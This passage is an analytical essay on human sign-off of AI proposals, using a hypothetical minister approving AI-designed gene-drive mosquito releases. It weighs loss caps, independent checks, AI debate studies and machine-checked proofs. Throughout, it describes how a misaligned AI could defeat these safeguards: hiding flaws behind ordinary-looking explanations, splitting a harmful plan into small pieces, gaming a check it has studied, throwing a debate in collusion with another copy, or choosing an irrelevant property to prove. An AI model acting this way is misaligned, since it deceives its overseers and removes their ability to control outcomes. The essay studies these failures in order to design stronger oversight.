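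"Understanding" an action is also a vague standard, because a reviewer will understand some of the action's consequences but not others, and she can't rule out the ones she has never thought of. Asking how much she would like the plan if it had been her own idea ignores how the plan was chosen. Her own ideas can go wrong too, but she knows her reasons for them, and a hidden flaw would be bad luck. A capable AI may have gone through millions of plans to find one that serves its purpose and comes with an ordinary-looking explanation, so it might have chosen the plan because of the hidden flaw.

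Suppose she feels that she understands 10% of the good releases. If no bad release gave her that feeling, the rule would be worth 0.98, a tenth of the good releases' total value. If 5% of bad releases did, the rule would be worth 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, and she would do better to ban all releases.

### Capping the loss

Capping the loss from a bad release at 100 instead of 1,000 raises the value of letting the AI act from −10.2 to +7.8. The cap limits the damage whether the cause is a mistake or sabotage.

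It also leaves more room for the minister to be wrong about the AI. Letting the AI act is now better than a ban as long as fewer than about 9% of releases are bad, whereas the limit was about 1% before. If honest mistakes stayed at 1.5% and she estimated the chance of a hostile proposal at 7% instead of 0.5%, letting the AI act would still be better than a ban.

Limits usually reduce the benefit too, because a drive that stays near the release site protects fewer people. If the limit cut the gain from 10 to 1 and the loss from 1,000 to 100, the expected value would be 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, which is still worse than refusing. With the loss at 100, the release has to keep more than a fifth of its original benefit to be better than refusing.

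If the AI designs the drive and assures the minister that it will die out after twenty generations, she is trusting the AI's word again. An island is a limit she can see for herself, but Esvelt argues that field trials should rely on genetic limits rather than geography. Geneticists independent of the AI can at least study in cages whether a drive is the localised kind, because that depends on how it is built. That question is much easier to answer than what will happen to the wetlands.

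The limit also has to cover the total possible loss across releases. Ten releases that can each lose 100 could together do as much damage as the single release the cap was meant to prevent, and an AI with different goals could split a large plan into pieces that each look harmless. A yearly budget for the combined risk would prevent this, but it would also block some good releases once it ran out.

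Once a minister has set a limit on how much loss the country can bear, her signature on proposals she can't judge only gets in the way. Setting the limit is her useful decision, and she can make it without knowing any ecology and before the AI has proposed anything.

### A check the AI has no hand in

Some actions have no natural limit, such as releasing a gene drive that spreads through a whole species. For these, the minister needs evidence from somewhere else. Suppose a check passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and she signs whatever passes. Her sign-off is then worth 0.9 × 9.8 − 0.2 × 20 = +4.82, which is better than refusing everything.

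If an AI with different goals has studied the check and always passes it, honest mistakes still lose only 3 on average, but hostile proposals lose the full 5, so the total is 8.82 − 8 = +0.82. The total would fall to −0.19 if the chance of a hostile proposal were 0.6% instead of 0.5%. If the check caught hostile proposals as often as honest mistakes, that chance could rise to about 2.8% before refusing became better.

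Much of the value of a check therefore depends on whether the AI can prepare for it. The AI has a good chance of doing so if it wrote the ecological model, picked the laboratory or knows the test in advance.

The minister's signature adds nothing to the 4.82. A program that released the mosquitoes whenever the check passed would achieve the same result, as long as the minister signs everything that passes and the AI can't tamper with the program.

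### A second adviser on the other side

An explanation from the AI may help the minister see why a good plan is good. If the plan is bad, she needs to hear what is wrong with it, and the AI that proposed it is a poor source of that criticism. She could ask a second AI to find faults in the proposal.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this called debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would tend to win even if the judge knew much less than the debaters.

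*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from the first experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser if the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that in this setting, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But when the debaters had no private information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own.

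In newer experiments the judges are closer to the minister's position, because they start with opinions of their own, which may be wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was the right one about half the time. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

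The single-adviser sessions resemble an ordinary sign-off, where one AI makes its case to a person who can ask questions. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end. Across all these sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

Carro and colleagues ran their study with 507 people on scientific topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement and then, in the debate sessions, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while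 a single adviser barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to the more confident ones produced the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate brought no further improvement.

The table below uses the mosquito example to give a sense of whether such judges would be good enough for the minister. It treats approving a release like accepting a statement as true. For the debates, it assumes that judges are equally accurate on true and false statements, which can't be checked from the published totals. The last row counts only judgements in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, about 28% of the total, and treats the rest as refusals.

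| Judges | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | −4.3 |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% | +0.9 |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 42% | −2.8 |
| Debate, then a weighted vote (Carro and colleagues) | 65% | 35% | −0.5 |
| Debate, confident judgements only (Carro and colleagues) | 21% | 7% | +0.6 |

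Signing after hearing one persuasive AI is much worse than a ban. Debate is better than a ban in the COVID-19 study and worse in the other, perhaps because the COVID-19 judges knew more to begin with and could question debaters who cited sources. A minister who heard a debate and signed only when she felt very sure would do slightly better than a ban, but she would turn down about four-fifths of the good releases. These judges were paid participants in an online study, and a minister with weeks to spend and a staff to help her might do better. But she might do worse against debaters trained to exploit her in particular, which these were not.

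In both experiments somebody knew the right answer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at picking the right answer. If the question is which mosquito will fill the empty niche, both AIs may be guessing. A second adviser could still help by pointing out that nobody knows, which the first AI left out of its confident message.

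The opposition also has to be real. The researchers assigned the two sides, and the models argued as instructed. Two copies of one model may both miss the same honest mistake. They may also share a hidden goal, and if both would gain from the release, the one opposing it can argue badly on purpose and lose. An adviser from a competing company would be safer, especially if it were rewarded for every flaw that the minister's own scientists could confirm. If it objects to everything, she learns little from its objections. But she can take some comfort when an adviser that leans towards no finds nothing to object to, for the same reason that, in the earlier model of biased advisers, one that leans towards yes is believable when it says no.

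A skilled debater may also learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which the judge's systematic errors let a dishonest debater win. They also cite an experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained models through debate in front of a weaker AI judge. The models got better at mathematics but also learned to trick the judge.

Handing the judging to another AI doesn't reliably solve this. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people, which reached 78.5%, above the human judges.

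Debate differs from most other checks because it can't produce an answer without a judge. The minister can be that judge, and without the second adviser her signature would be uninformed. But the judge could be someone else. If a panel voted after the debate and she signed whatever it decided, the value would come from the debate and the panel, and she would add only her authority.

### Proofs that a machine checks

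Some claims allow a stricter test. A fairly short program can check a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it then doesn't matter whether a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. It also doesn't matter whether the AI has different goals, because flattery that might sway a minister has no effect on the checker.

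Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for most purposes. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took experts about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

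The libraries already came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem compiled each library and one of its tests into a single program. Their software then turned the program into a mathematical statement, roughly that it finishes without a crash or memory error on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and Rocq, an established proof checker, checked it. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it.

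The project covered 239 tests and uncovered hundreds of bugs. When Claude found one, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version. The easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to remove what it does, so Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the code during the work, and logged and audited every one.

The proofs are correct, but somebody still has to judge whether the proved property covers the harm they fear. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its test opens the data, reads once and stops, and one can prove that this never crashes on any input up to the limit. But the library compares each request with the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. Any ordinary program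 that reads twice can trigger this bug, and the proof doesn't cover it because the test reads only once.

Lim and colleagues made up this example to promote their method, which uses tests that cover every permitted way of calling a library. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as a challenge, because proofs about them are harder to write. Their general point doesn't depend on the method. EconoTimes likewise notes that Anthropic's guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

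In the mosquito case, it is hard even to state the property to be proved. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time, warns enthusiasts in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". A rule that two traffic lights are never green at once is easy to express. "No deadlier mosquito will move in" would have to become a statement about a model of the wetland, and a proof would then hold for the model. Nobody can say whether the real wetland behaves like the model. An AI with different goals that knows which property it has to prove can also choose a plan that satisfies the property but does harm the property doesn't cover. This corresponds to the case in the numbers above where hostile proposals always pass and the check is worth only 0.82.

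A proof could be more useful for the machinery around the release. Suppose a computer controls the doors of the building where the mosquitoes live. Engineers could ask for a proof that its software never lets out more than 10,000 insects, or never opens a door without a valid signature from the minister's office. The proof would not cover the ecological effects, and even 10,000 gene-drive mosquitoes may be too many. But it would make a limit harder to get around, and the minister could understand what had been proved without help.

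The checker has to be right as well, and an AI trying to get a false proof accepted has good reason to look for flaws in it. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its developers proved the checker correct, then compared it with another checker that has no such proof, using about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. Keel never crashed or hung. The same tests found at least five bugs in the other checker, including two that no other method had found.

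The value here comes from the proof and the choice of property. In Anthropic's project, the properties came from existing tests, so Claude didn't choose what to prove. If the AI also wrote the statement to be proved, it could pick one that was true but irrelevant. The best place for a human signature is therefore on the statement, before anyone has written a proof. The minister can take her time, ask independent engineers whether the statement covers what she is afraid of, and then let the machine check every later proposal without her.

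### The case for keeping the signature

In all of these arrangements, a program could give the final approval instead of the minister. The best reason to keep the minister's approval is that it makes somebody carry out the check. A release that needs nobody's approval can go ahead even when the second adviser is unavailable or the money for an independent study has run out. A minister whose name will be on the release has a reason to ask for the study, and if the laboratory won't ship without her signature, she can insist on it.

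A program can enforce some of this, for example by refusing to run code that arrives without a valid proof. But a minister who knows no ecology can notice that the second adviser raised no serious objections, or that an "independent" study repeats the AI's forecasts word for word, and a program would have more trouble noticing either.

The sign-off also lets her refuse a proposal for a reason that nobody built into the check. Suppose she signs nearly everything that passes the earlier check but refuses when something looks odd. If this stops 10% of the bad proposals that got through and 1% of the good ones, the value of the sign-off rises from 4.82 to 5.13. If her suspicions are worthless and she refuses 1% of good and bad proposals alike, the value falls by only 0.05. Her refusals raise the value if she refuses bad proposals more than about 2.2 times as often as good ones.

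This case for the signature depends on the check coming first. The AI may tell her that there is no time for a second opinion in this case, or that the proof will follow next week. If she signs anyway, her approval is as uninformed as it was at the start. She can guard against this with a narrower rule of always refusing to sign a release that arrives without its check. She can follow that rule without knowing anything about mosquitoes or the AI's goals.
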